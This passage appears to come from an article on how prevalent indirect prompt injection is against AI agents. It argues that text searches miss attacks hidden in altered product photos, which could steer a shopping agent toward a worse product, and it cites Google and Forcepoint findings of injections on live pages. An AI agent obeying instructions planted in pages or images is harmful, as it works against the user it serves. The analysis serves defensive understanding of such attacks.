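Finding no cases is weak evidence that nobody uses these attacks. A search for suspicious phrases would miss altered product photos even if thousands existed, because the photos contain no such phrases. If these searches had a 2% chance of detecting a campaign that used such photos, finding nothing would lower the odds that the campaign exists by only 2%.

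Other attacks leave little public evidence. Common Crawl doesn't include emails, private messages or most social media. A user whose agent chose a slightly worse product may never suspect an attack, and a company that discovers one may not disclose it.

Such attacks might also really be rare. Google suggests that injection used to be difficult and that AI systems often failed to carry out harmful actions even when an attack worked, so criminals had little to gain. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint published its own evidence of injections on live pages in the same week as Google.

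Searching for altered images directly would also be difficult, because detectors as unreliable as those in WAInjectBench would return mostly false alarms when run on millions of product photos.
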